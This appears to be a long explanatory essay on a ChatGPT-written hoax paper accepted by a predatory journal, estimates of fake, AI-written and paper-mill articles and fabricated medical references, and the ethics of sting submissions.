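Among suspected predatory journals that reached a decision, between 78% and 92% accepted the test paper. That is the fairer rate to apply to Diago, because his journal had invited him to submit and answered his emails, so it was clearly still operating. The comparison holds even if the publisher was never on Beall's List, since Stockemer and Fakri, like Diago, chose some of their journals from spam. His chances of acceptance may even have been better than average, because he replied to the journal, while the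 invented authors at Virginia Tech never replied to anyone.

On the other hand, Diago's paper was far sillier than the Virginia Tech team's, because he wanted it to fail the quick look that theirs were meant to survive. The closest thing to an acceptance rate for an openly absurd paper comes from a 2017 sting that Retraction Watch covered. A blogger known as Neuroskeptic wrote a paper about midi-chlorians, the microscopic creatures that give the Jedi their powers in the *Star Wars* films, and sent it to nine journals. Four accepted it. With so few journals, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in five to nearly three in four, but the result does suggest that absurdity lowers a paper's chance of acceptance.

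Diago's chances were therefore probably better than even, and perhaps much better. His success adds very little to the evidence from the larger experiments. Adding his journal to the 65 that made a decision in the Virginia Tech experiment would raise the acceptance rate from 84.6% to 84.8%. A rejection would have lowered it to 83.3%, a change more than five times as large.

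## How common fake and AI-written papers are in journals

Test-submission experiments show how often journals accept a bad paper, but the number of bad papers in print also depends on how many people submit them. To estimate how many are in print, researchers have to search published papers. They didn't write these papers, so they can't be certain which are fake and have to rely on telltale signs. Any such sign will appear in some honest papers and be missing from some dishonest ones.

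Any estimate also depends on what is being counted. ChatGPT wrote Diago's paper, the study it describes never took place, and the journal barely reviewed it. Many papers fit only one of these descriptions. For example, the undergraduates in the Ottawa experiment wrote their own essays, and a scientist with poor English may ask a chatbot to rewrite the report of a sound study.

### The paper Spinellis did not write

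In *False authorship* (2025), Diomidis Spinellis, who researches software at universities in Athens and Delft, says a colleague asked him to summarise one of his articles for their MBA programme's newsletter. The colleague had found the article, "Global Business Strategies in the Digital Age", on Google Scholar, but Spinellis had never seen it. The *Global International Journal of Innovative Research* had published it under his name in December 2023, with his real affiliation and a valid DOI.

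He quickly concluded that a chatbot had written it. The structure was formulaic, the promised evidence was missing, and "delve" appeared three times. The reference list contained real and influential works, but the text cited none of them, which gave him a way to search the rest of the journal.

In September 2024 Spinellis downloaded the journal's entire website of 220 articles. The journal's citation style puts a name or a year in brackets, so he wrote a script to count the brackets before each reference list. This crude count found ten apparent citations in the article under his own name, presumably because brackets have other uses. The four articles he lists from the high end of the ranking had between 272 and 376.

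He then read the 53 articles with the fewest brackets and judged at least 48 of them to be mostly AI-generated. The other five showed signs of human involvement. He also read ten articles with the most brackets, and people seemed to have written all of them. He ran five articles from each group through Turnitin's AI detector. The five with few brackets scored between 82% and 100%, and the five with many brackets all scored below 20%, the lowest band that Turnitin reports.

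The 48 articles make up 22% of the journal. The true share could be higher, because Spinellis did not read the 157 articles in the middle of the ranking, and a chatbot can add citations when asked. Some of the 48 could be false alarms, because he judged by eye, knew which articles his script had ranked as suspicious, and used Turnitin, which doesn't reveal how its detector works. Comparing the two ends of the ranking also makes a test look more accurate than it is, since the hard cases lie in between. Spinellis acknowledges most of this, and adds that he can't tell from one journal how common the practice is elsewhere.

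At its launch, the journal seems to have published AI-written articles under the names of professors at well-known universities, probably to make itself look respectable. Its first five articles were of this kind. The contact addresses were often wrong, which would have kept curious readers from reaching the real professors. Two of the supposed authors, Christodoulos Floudas and Georges Guiochon, had died years before the articles carrying their names appeared.

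Most of the other AI-written articles list authors with working email addresses, many of them in Indonesia, where the publisher is based. These authors apparently wanted a publication for their CVs, and the journal charged $500. One author told Spinellis that the editors may have been posting ready-made articles online and then inviting people to add their names. Kendall and Teixeira da Silva had predicted a similar complete package in 2023, though the evidence for it here is one person's email.

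The last of the falsely attributed papers appeared when the journal that ran them had published only 52 of its 220 articles. They therefore can't be the "predominant group" in that journal as a whole, as a feature about the case in the medical journal JMIR describes them. The feature reports that the fake Spinellis paper was cited three times within months. When Spinellis checked, at least eight articles from the journal that published the fakes had been cited, and an AI-written article had been cited in conference proceedings from Springer Nature.

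After Spinellis complained publicly and wrote to the other authors, the journal's website disappeared. It later came back with only the fake article under his name missing. A Google Scholar search for "Spinellis business" still returned a Semantic Scholar copy of the fake as the first result.

### Famous computer scientists in new journals

Google Scholar also alerted Alan Said, a computer scientist at the University of Gothenburg, to a paper he had not written. It appeared in the *American International Journal of Research and Innovation*, according to *‘AI Slop’ Papers Published Under Prominent Academics’ Names*, a Times Higher Education investigation (Asaf, 2026). The paper was about AI and sustainable development, which is close enough to Said's own subject that a colleague might have believed he wrote it.

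Said complained to the company that had registered the journal's web address, which told him the article was gone. It was still online, but under somebody else's name, and two days later the name had changed again. The changes were probably not a clerical error. Asaf saw screenshots of all three versions.

Said found two more journals with similar graphics and the same editor-in-chief and board. One had published dozens of papers under the names of well-known researchers, including Fei-Fei Li and Christopher Manning of Stanford and Stuart Russell and Michael I. Jordan of Berkeley. Several of the academics listed in the journals confirmed that they had not written the papers or agreed to the use of their names. All three web addresses dated from 2026, but the sites showed archives going back several years, much like the backdated records on Zenodo.

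All three journals advertise publication fees. One charges $80 for a paper with up to four authors but only $10 for a paper with five or more. The journals presumably use the famous names to attract paying customers. Said worried that a new PhD student might see his name and think it was fine to submit there.

Asaf has strong evidence that the journals misuse people's names, because the victims could say whether they had written the papers. The evidence that AI wrote the papers is weaker and comes largely from how they read. For example, Said thought the one published under his name looked AI-generated and had no content. The three journals also seem to be a single operation, so they are little evidence of how many other such journals exist.

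The cardiologist Eric Topol has disowned a paper in the same way. Telecare Aware's *Even famous doctors have their identity stolen* quotes him calling it fraudulent and AI-generated, and notes that the link to it soon stopped working. The publisher's web address included the word "PubMed", the name of the US government's index of medical research. Fame made Topol, Said and Spinellis attractive to impersonate, but it also made it likely that someone would tell them about the fake papers, which an obscure researcher might never discover.

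Spinellis proposes to tie DOIs to ORCIDs, the personal identifiers that many researchers already use. A publisher could attach a paper to someone's ORCID only after that person had logged in and agreed. This would make impersonation harder, as long as someone had checked who each ORCID belonged to, but it would not stop authors from willingly signing a chatbot's work.

### Fabricated references in medical papers

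Fabricated references are easier to test for than a chatbot's prose because a cited work either exists or doesn't. In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and others (2026) checked references in 2,471,758 papers that PubMed Central had made openly available between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. PubMed Central is selective, so most of these papers should come from better journals than Diago's.

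The papers contained 125.6 million references. The researchers kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed number, which identifies a single article. Their software looked up each number and compared the article's real title and other details with those in the reference. A series of filters then removed mismatches caused by formatting. One filter, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, was used to separate invented titles from sloppy ones. For example, a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID" was a shortened version of a real title. The software then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classed a reference as fabricated only if none of the four contained it.

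This left 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The yearly rates rose steeply.

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference | Per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 |

The share of affected papers therefore grew about tenfold. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports a twelvefold increase, using the letter's other measure, which rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. That measure appears to count fake references rather than papers, so a paper with five fakes counts five times. Both measures show much the same growth, but the one in the table is better for judging how many papers have the problem.

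Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without knowing the system's verdicts. They put its precision, the share of flagged references that really are fabricated, at 91%. At that rate, about 3,680 of the 4,046 flagged references are fabrications and about 360 were flagged by mistake. Errors on this scale can't explain a tenfold rise unless the system became far less accurate on recent papers.

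Topaz and colleagues did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that their system finds, and it may be low. An invented work has no PubMed number of its own, so the system could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another article's number. The researchers describe the 23% of references they left out as mainly websites, books and other material that PubMed does not index, but that group would also include any invented article without a number. The true rate is probably higher than one in 277, perhaps much higher.

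The letter lists paper mills, deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible causes. AI is the most likely reason for the recent growth, because earlier studies found that language models fabricated between 30% and 69% of the references they produced on biomedical subjects. The audit can't show which cause applies to a given paper, and many of the affected papers may report real research. Those papers averaged 1.4 fabricated references each, while a typical paper in the sample had about 50 references. One or two fakes could easily come from an author who asked a chatbot to fill a gap and didn't check the answer.

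In HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*, Topaz mentions a paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fake. He worries that doctors and people who write clinical guidelines have no way of knowing when the evidence behind a claim does not exist. Readers can check a reference by quickly searching for its title, but few will check all 30.

### Estimates of what paper mills produce

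Paper mills were selling manuscripts long before ChatGPT. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* cites an estimate that mills produced between 2% and 46% of the manuscripts that journals received from 2019 to 2021. The range is too wide to give a useful average, and it covers submissions, so the share in print will be lower at journals that reject most of the mills' manuscripts.

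*Fake publications in biomedical science* estimates that 5.8% of papers published in 2023 were fake, or about 107,800 papers. The estimate relies on red flags, which are features that make a paper suspicious but don't prove it is fake. Most of the flagged papers came from Chinese hospitals (69.8% in 2020). That may reflect where paper mills find their customers, but it also means that a real study from a Chinese hospital is more likely to look suspicious. The paper also lists other estimates, from 0.1% of Chinese publications in 2011 to between 5% and 10% at a pharmacology journal and a cancer journal.

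The estimate for 2023 is 19 times the number of biomedical papers that journals retracted that year. If it is even roughly right, retractions are a poor measure of the amount of fraud. They depend on when a publisher decides to act. *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* reports that Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill articles after buying the publisher Hindawi, and shut down 19 journals over two years. A chart of retractions would show a sudden rise because Wiley had started clearing up fraud, not because fraud had suddenly increased.

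Richardson, Hong and colleagues estimated in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (*PNAS*, 2025) that the number of suspected paper-mill products doubles every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature as a whole takes about 15 years to double. At those rates, the number of suspected papers grows by about 59% a year and the literature by about 5%.

The fraudulent share of the literature would then grow by a factor of about 1.5 every year. Starting from 1%, it would pass 100% in a little over 11 years, which is impossible, so the estimate can describe a period of rapid growth but not a long-term trend.

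The researchers searched records from *PLOS ONE*, Hindawi's journals, IEEE conferences and several large collections of literature for signs of organisation as well as individual bad papers. At *PLOS ONE*, 0.25% of the editors had handled 30.2% of the articles that were later retracted. Workload alone could explain that concentration only if those editors had handled an extraordinary number of articles. The team also traced images shared between papers, which can connect articles whose authors have no obvious link to each other.

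These methods suit organised fraud, because a mill that makes hundreds of papers will reuse pictures and return to editors who have accepted its work before. Someone who generates a single paper at home, as Diago did, reuses nothing and knows no editors, so a network analysis has no links to find. The estimate also counts *suspected* papers, whose number rises when there is more fraud but also when more people look for it. The growth rate alone can't show how much of the rise comes from each. *PNAS* received the manuscript in September 2024, so the estimate can't reflect how paper mills have used the AI models of the past two years.

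Rapid growth helps to reconcile two figures that seem to conflict. *Machine learning based screening* cites more than 400,000 suspected paper-mill papers over 20 years, an average of about 20,000 a year, which is far below 107,800. But if the number doubles every 1.5 years, the latest year accounts for about 37% of all the papers to date. An output of 107,800 in that year would then imply a total of about 290,000, which is the same order of magnitude as 400,000. The two figures come from different methods, so their rough agreement is only mildly reassuring.

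### Mathematics

Ilka Agricola, who led a working group on fraudulent publishing for two international mathematics organisations, believes that fake and nonsense papers in mathematics now outnumber serious ones. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (Schubotz and Solovej, 2025) summarises the group's report for European mathematicians. The report documents predatory journals, paper mills and the manipulation of bibliometrics, the publication and citation counts that universities use to compare researchers.

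Mathematics might be badly affected because mathematicians generally publish and cite less than medical researchers do, so a small group that trades citations can rise quickly in a ranking. A fake theorem also needs no invented patients or photographs, so investigators lack some of the evidence they use in biology.

Still, a majority is far more than the 5.8% estimated for biomedicine, and Agricola's figure is better treated as an expert's judgement than as a measurement. The figure depends on what she counts. Classing every paper in a predatory journal as nonsense would give a very high number, but it could include correct proofs by honest mathematicians who were fooled into submitting there. Counting only papers that a specialist had read and found worthless would give a lower number and take years of work. The figure also depends on whether a weak paper by an engineer, with a few equations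 in it, counts as mathematics.

Schubotz and Solovej recommend zbMATH Open, a free database of mathematical literature, as a guide to which journals are sound. They also discuss formal proofs, which authors write in a language a computer can check line by line. A valid formal proof shows that the theorem follows from its assumptions, whichever journal publishes it. No other field in this section has an equivalent, because a computer can't check, for example, whether the patients in a medical study existed.

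### Screening journals by computer

Some researchers have tried to identify bad journals instead of bad papers. Cabells has its staff check suspect journals by hand, which is slow. Zhuang and colleagues, led from Boulder by Daniel Acuña, trained an AI system to do the first round of checking. University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025) says that Acuña gets emails several times a week from supposed editors who offer to publish his work for a large fee.

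The analysis covered about 15,000 journals, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect 'predatory' journals* (2025). The questionable ones tended to publish an unusually high number of articles and to have authors who listed many affiliations and often cited themselves. If about 1,000 journals were questionable, that would be roughly one in 15.

None of these features is misconduct. A respectable open-access journal may publish thousands of articles, a doctor may work for both a hospital and a university, and a researcher in a small field will have to cite their own earlier work. The features are informative in combination, but the system is bound to flag some sound journals. A wrong flag does more damage here than in an audit of references because it casts doubt on everyone who has published in the journal. A university could reasonably use the results to decide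 which journals its librarians should check first.

The one-in-15 figure doesn't measure the share of papers that are fake, because fakes can also appear in good journals, questionable journals can publish good papers, and journals differ greatly in size.

### Papers that pass every test

Most of these methods depend on someone having been careless. Spinellis found articles whose makers had left out citations, and the *Lancet* audit found references that nobody had looked up. Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for ChatGPT's stock phrases and found authors who had not read their own papers. All three searches would have missed fake papers that were prepared more carefully.

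*Disclosure is not documentation*, published in August 2026, reviews evidence that AI detectors can miss text that an AI has rewritten and can mistake a human scientist's writing for a machine's. Even a perfect detector would not show what the AI had done. In Times Higher Education's *Tackle 'AI slop' in education research 'or lose teacher trust'*, a critic named Vainker complained of undeclared AI text in the journals of the British Educational Research Association, mostly in papers by authors from China. Asked whether they might simply have wanted better English, he agreed that this was plausible for about a third of the cases. He called many of the others "just terrible", a judgement about the research that required reading the papers, and described one with a results section of eight lines.

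Diago's paper shows how much these checks can miss. The *Lancet* audit would have skipped the citations of Cheatillo and his colleagues, which have no PubMed numbers, even if the journal had been in PubMed Central. It might have caught the citations that the reviewer demanded, because Diago seems to have combined invented titles with the details of real articles. Richardson and colleagues' methods would have found no paper mill and no shared images. The Boulder system might have flagged the journal, but would not have examined the paper.

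If a future audit finds fewer fabricated references, authors may have become more honest, or they may have switched to better software, such as the automated research system that Skuse tried on *IEEE Access*.

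## Arguments for and against hoax papers

Most readers who commented on Diago's account on Retraction Watch seem to have enjoyed it, but one asked about taking legal action against him. This reader claimed "an editor's perspective" and experience lecturing on research integrity. The reader also asked whether a fake submission broke the guidelines of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, and promised to send Diago's name to every publisher so they could blacklist him.

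Diago answered that COPE's guidelines are about how editors should run a sound editorial process. He invited the critic to circulate his name as long as the article went with it, and suggested skipping the journals on Beall's List to save work. Diago, who had himself used the name Pascual Chiago, also addressed the critic by the posted name and added "if that is your real name". The critic replied that faking is not amusing and that anyone who wants to prove something should "prove it ethically".

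Diago had avoided the question about the guidelines. Teixeira da Silva (2021), in *Assessing the Ethics of Stings*, reviewed the guidelines of COPE and two similar organisations and found no clause on stings, a common name for hoaxes meant to catch a journal out. However, several of the rules treat fake content in a paper as unethical and make no exception for hoaxes. The critic therefore has a case under the guidelines as written, but they don't settle whether hoaxers deserve an exception.

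### What a hoax can prove

Defenders of hoaxes point out that they produce public evidence against a specific journal. A training course can warn researchers about predatory journals in general, but a researcher invited by the *Clinical Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* needs to know about that journal, and can now read its emails from the hoax. This evidence helps authors who would otherwise be deceived, though it might also show those who want a quick publication where to get one.

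Such evidence is also hard to get by asking. Siebert and Schreven (2019), in *Protean Uses of Trust*, interviewed 28 biomedical scientists in the UK about hoaxes. One said that editors will obviously say their system works, because saying otherwise would devalue their journal. Others thought that hoaxers had made their point often enough. Zen Faulkes, who has compiled a collection of hoaxes, calls the resulting fatigue YASP syndrome, for "Yet Another Sting Paper".

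COPE had the same reaction to Bohannon's cancer paper in 2013. It called the existence of journals with little or no peer review "of course not news", and worried that press coverage would cast doubt on honest journals too. But COPE also admitted that some questionable journals were among its own members, and took the experiment as a reason to improve its checks. According to Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib (2016), who are critics of Bohannon, the DOAJ removed 114 journals from its directory and an association of open-access publishers ended the membership of two companies. These organisations already knew that bad journals existed, but they acted when specific ones were named.

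Diago's hoax exposed only one journal, which a reader said had been under suspicion for years. The correspondence is useful to a researcher deciding whether to answer the same invitation, but the hoax adds very little to what is known about publishing.

### Whether the deception wronged anyone

Much of the published case against hoaxes comes from Jaime Teixeira da Silva, who also co-wrote the 2023 forecast about ChatGPT and predatory journals. He and Al-Khatib objected that Bohannon had used false names and institutions and had ignored the journals' rules, such as the ban on sending one paper to several journals at once. They expected that a working scientist who did the same to Elsevier or Springer Nature would be banned from publishing, and they saw no reason to hold journalists to a lower standard.

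Teixeira da Silva, Turp and Daly (2025) go further in *Sting operations in biomedical publishing violate truthfulness and undermine trust in research*, arguing that research depends on people telling the truth, so a hoaxer becomes untrustworthy in the same way as a fraudster. They compare stings to fighting fire with fire and consider the anonymity of stings at least as bad as fake research.

The point about anonymity doesn't apply well to Diago. Most fraudsters sign their own names because they want the credit, but Diago used a false name to avoid it, then told the story under his real one. The fake receipt is harder to defend, because the journal had accepted the paper days earlier and the deception no longer tested anything.

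Neil Levy, a philosopher who studies trust, treats betraying someone's trust as a pro tanto wrong in *In Trust We Trust* (2022), meaning that it counts against an action but other reasons can outweigh it. In his example, a man trusts you to keep quiet about his plan to extort money from vulnerable people, and normally you ought to betray him. A journal that promises review, skips most of it and threatens authors over invoices resembles that man. But betraying him is right because it protects his victims, so a hoaxer can use the same justification only if he warns the authors at risk. Diago did that when he published his account, whatever part revenge played in his decision.

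It's also doubtful that the journal trusted Diago at all. Levy says trust involves putting doubts aside, and whoever accepted Chiago's paper seems not to have cared whether it was true. Another reader objected more bluntly that Diago's critic had assumed a predatory journal has an academic editor at all. Nobody outside the journal can be sure that it has none, but anyone who read the paper and still approved it has little to complain about.

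Other researchers would have more reason to complain. The journal mistakenly put the hoax's title on every page of another team's article, and a duller title would have done the team less harm. Honest authors who published in the journal may also find that colleagues now think less of their work, although the hoax mostly revealed a weakness the journal already had.

Hoaxes sent to many journals do more harm to honest people. One editor told Siebert and Schreven that after reviewing a hoax paper they would be angry and might never review for that journal again. The editor-in-chief of the Bentham journal that accepted Davis's SCIgen paper resigned over it. The harm can also be small. Hackett, Moulton and Raff (2013), in *Passing the test*, report that their journal, *Biology Open*, was one of Bohannon's targets and that its editor rejected the paper without sending it to reviewers. Diago wrote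 to a single journal, which had been pestering him for a paper, so the objection about wasted time hardly applies to him.

Teixeira da Silva and colleagues want researchers to expose fake research through critical scholarship instead of hoaxes. Spinellis did roughly that, without deceiving anyone, when he analysed the 220 articles of the journal that had stolen his name. But he could study only what the journal had published. To see the emails between submission and acceptance, a researcher has to submit a paper or get the emails from willing authors, as the FTC did with OMICS.

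Teixeira da Silva and Al-Khatib accept some stings. They approve of reporters from *Science* who posed as graduate students to investigate Chinese agencies that sell authorship, because the deception was a last resort. They also warn that people could cover up fraudulent research by claiming it was a sting. Diago is fairly safe from that suspicion, since he had filled the reference list with cheats before he submitted the paper. A hoaxer with a more plausible paper would be safer leaving a dated statement with a colleague before submitting it.

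### The "grievance studies" ruling

At least one university has formally ruled on a hoax of this kind. In 2017 and 2018, Peter Boghossian of Portland State University (not the Paul Boghossian who wrote about Sokal), James Lindsay and Helen Pluckrose wrote 20 hoax papers for journals in gender studies and related fields they call "grievance studies". Journals accepted seven and published four. In the best-known paper, the supposed author claims to have inspected the genitals of 10,000 dogs and questioned their owners about their sexuality, and concludes that training men like dogs could reduce rape culture.

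The university acted against Boghossian alone, because the other two did not work at one. It ran two proceedings:

- A committee of inquiry considered whether he had fabricated data. In November 2018 its members unanimously called the dog paper "an unambiguous example of research data fabrication" and found grounds for a further investigation.
- The institutional review board, which protects people who take part in research, considered the journals' editors and reviewers. In December it decided that they had been human subjects and that Boghossian should have obtained its approval.

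In July 2019 the university barred him from sponsored research and research on human subjects until he took a training course, according to *Portland State bans professor from research for getting ‘grievance studies’ hoaxes published*, a report on the conservative news site The College Fix. He resigned in 2021.

In Areo's *Academic Freedom or Social Justice* (2019), Lindsay and Pluckrose replied that the rules on fabrication exist to stop researchers who advance their careers with false data and never mean to admit it. They also argued that nobody can audit a journal after asking its editors for consent. On Academe Blog, Wilson (2019) likewise defended deception as a way to uncover wrongdoing, citing the testers of different races who exposed discrimination in Donald Trump's rental housing in the 1970s.

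The argument about consent is weaker than it seems, because a review board can approve a study without requiring consent. Flier (2019), in *An exposé of lax publishing standards is not research misconduct*, reports that most of the experts he asked thought the hoax needed approval, but that most boards would have approved it and waived consent. Flier, a former dean of Harvard Medical School, therefore considered any breach minor. A reader replied that the missing review mattered, because a board could have asked whether the hoaxers would withdraw their papers before publication.

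Publication also matters to the charge of fabrication. The federal definition that Portland State uses is "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", which does not mention motive. The Embassy of Good Science's *‘The Grievance Studies Affair’ and Accusations of Data Fabrication*, a teaching case, considers the defence that the dog data were only a means of testing editors, and that the real results were the editors' decisions, which the hoaxers seem to have reported accurately. It still concludes that Boghossian fabricated data, though it treats this as much less serious than ordinary fraud. It also holds that withdrawing the paper after acceptance would have cleared him. Ivan Oransky of Retraction Watch similarly thought that if the hoaxers had kept the accepted papers out of print, their data would have differed little from the invented CVs that researchers use in audit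 studies.

An American ruling does not bind the University of Valencia, and the part about human subjects would apply poorly to Diago's case anyway. The Portland board based that part on its view that the project was a systematic investigation meant to produce general knowledge. Diago wrote to one journal and reported what it did, which is closer to journalism. The objection about fabrication applies much better, because his paper invents experiments on 60 pregnant women and the journal published it. Diago hadn't planned on publication, but he chose to leave the paper online after he saw it there.

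### A false medical study in the record

One of Diago's defenders on Retraction Watch saw no downside to the hoax, arguing that if garbage is going to pollute the system, it is best that "at least some of the garbage be manifest". Bohannon's other hoax supports this. In 2015 he published a study under a false name and institution in the *International Archives of Medicine*, with statistics chosen to suggest that chocolate helps people lose weight. He later boasted of having fooled millions. People could act on that study by eating chocolate, but they could not act on Diago's paper because its subject, Gyneco-Obstetric Algebraic Didactics, does not exist.

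The bad papers that reach doctors are usually plausible. Universo Abierto's *La investigación fraudulenta no desaparece cuando se publica, sigue siendo citada* (2026) describes an analysis in which Federica Silvi and Leslie McIntosh, who work at the company Digital Science, found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents often cite studies from a suspected paper mill. A guideline writer who opened Diago's paper would find it implausible and not cite it.

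That defence assumes that somebody opens the paper. Elicit's approving summary mentioned the pregnant mathematicians, which an attentive reader would still have found odd, but left out the prime-number cravings. Software that collects trials of anxiety treatments might extract the number of participants and miss everything that shows the paper is a joke. People miss jokes too, which is why Gizmodo (2016) complained about the *British Medical Journal*'s humorous Christmas papers, even though the data in those are real.

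Diago could have reduced the risk by speaking up sooner. He found the paper online in late November and went public on 30 January. A parody about neurosurgery on Saturn was quickly acknowledged as one by its authors on PubPeer, according to the blog Trial and Error. But disclosure does not always work. The bixonimania preprints stated that they were made up, and chatbots repeated them anyway. Diago's confession had evidently not reached Elicit, since the Wisconsin librarians' blog post that quoted Elicit's favourable summary drew on the comments under the confession.

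A retraction would do more, since it could also get the paper out of Elicit. Diago stopped writing to the journal before he knew it had published the paper, so he cannot have asked for a retraction. The journal might well have ignored him or asked for money first, but the push-scooter paper disappeared within a day once its authors admitted the hoax, and Diago would only have had to send one email. A retraction would have removed most of the harm, though probably not all of it, because copies remain, as one of Siebert and Schreven's scientists complained. Diago's failure to ask for one is the best criticism of what he did.

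### ChatGPT, Diago or the journal

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor of harm involving AI. It added the hoax on 5 February 2026, in an entry labelled as AI-generated. *AI-Generated Fake Article Exposes Predatory Scientific Journal* classes the event as an "AI Incident" rather than a hazard, because the article remained online and the harm was therefore "realized, not just potential". It lists the harm as reputational and public-interest, and the affected parties as business and the general public. According to a notice on the page, none of this should be reported as the OECD's official view.

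The entry is right that a false study in circulation is a harm of some kind, but the rest of its reasoning is poor. It refers to breaches of intellectual property standards and "applicable law" but doesn't identify a law or anyone whose property Diago took. It also doesn't name any reader the paper misled. Its headline describes the exposure of a predatory journal, which many people would count as a benefit, but the classification doesn't account for that.

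The entry also describes the misuse of ChatGPT as leading "directly" to the publication of fraudulent science. ChatGPT produced the absurd text Diago asked for, but that text hurt nobody while it was on his computer. Judging by earlier hoaxes, he could have published nonsense without a chatbot. The term "AI incident" better fits the fabricated references in medical papers, since AI probably accounts for much of their rise.

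The journal deserves most of the blame. It had promised readers and authors that it would review papers, had several chances to review this one, and put it online without even being paid. Diago deserves a smaller share for inventing a clinical study and leaving it published.

### Tests by a recognised body

One reader of Diago's account suggested making such tests official. The reader compared the paper to a radiotracer, a substance doctors follow through the body to find a leak, and to the work of "white hat" hackers, who break into systems to fix them. A regulator would send journals known fakes. A journal that accepted one would get a warning, and then risk losing its indexing and accreditation.

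Official testers could withdraw each paper on acceptance, which would keep false studies out of the record. Consent could be settled in advance if an index required journals to agree to occasional unannounced tests before listing them. Editors would then know that a fake might come but not when, unlike the editor at *IEEE Access*, who knew which papers to look out for. *Addressing researcher fraud* recommends something similar for individual scientists, arguing that the checks used in a sting should be standard procedure and not a secret measure against suspects.

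If a regulator tested journals with fake papers, the fakes would have to be obvious. In 1998 Fiona Godlee of the *British Medical Journal* sent a paper with eight deliberate mistakes to more than 200 of its regular reviewers. None found all eight, and some found none. A regulator that used such a paper would punish respectable journals, whereas a paper as silly as Diago's would catch only journals where nobody read the submissions.

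It is less clear who would run the tests. COPE said after Bohannon's experiment that it did not see its role as punishing journals that were genuinely trying to improve. The DOAJ is a more likely candidate, since it has removed journals after a sting. But the threat of losing a listing works only on journals that have one, and the reader who proposed the scheme thought Diago's journal did not.
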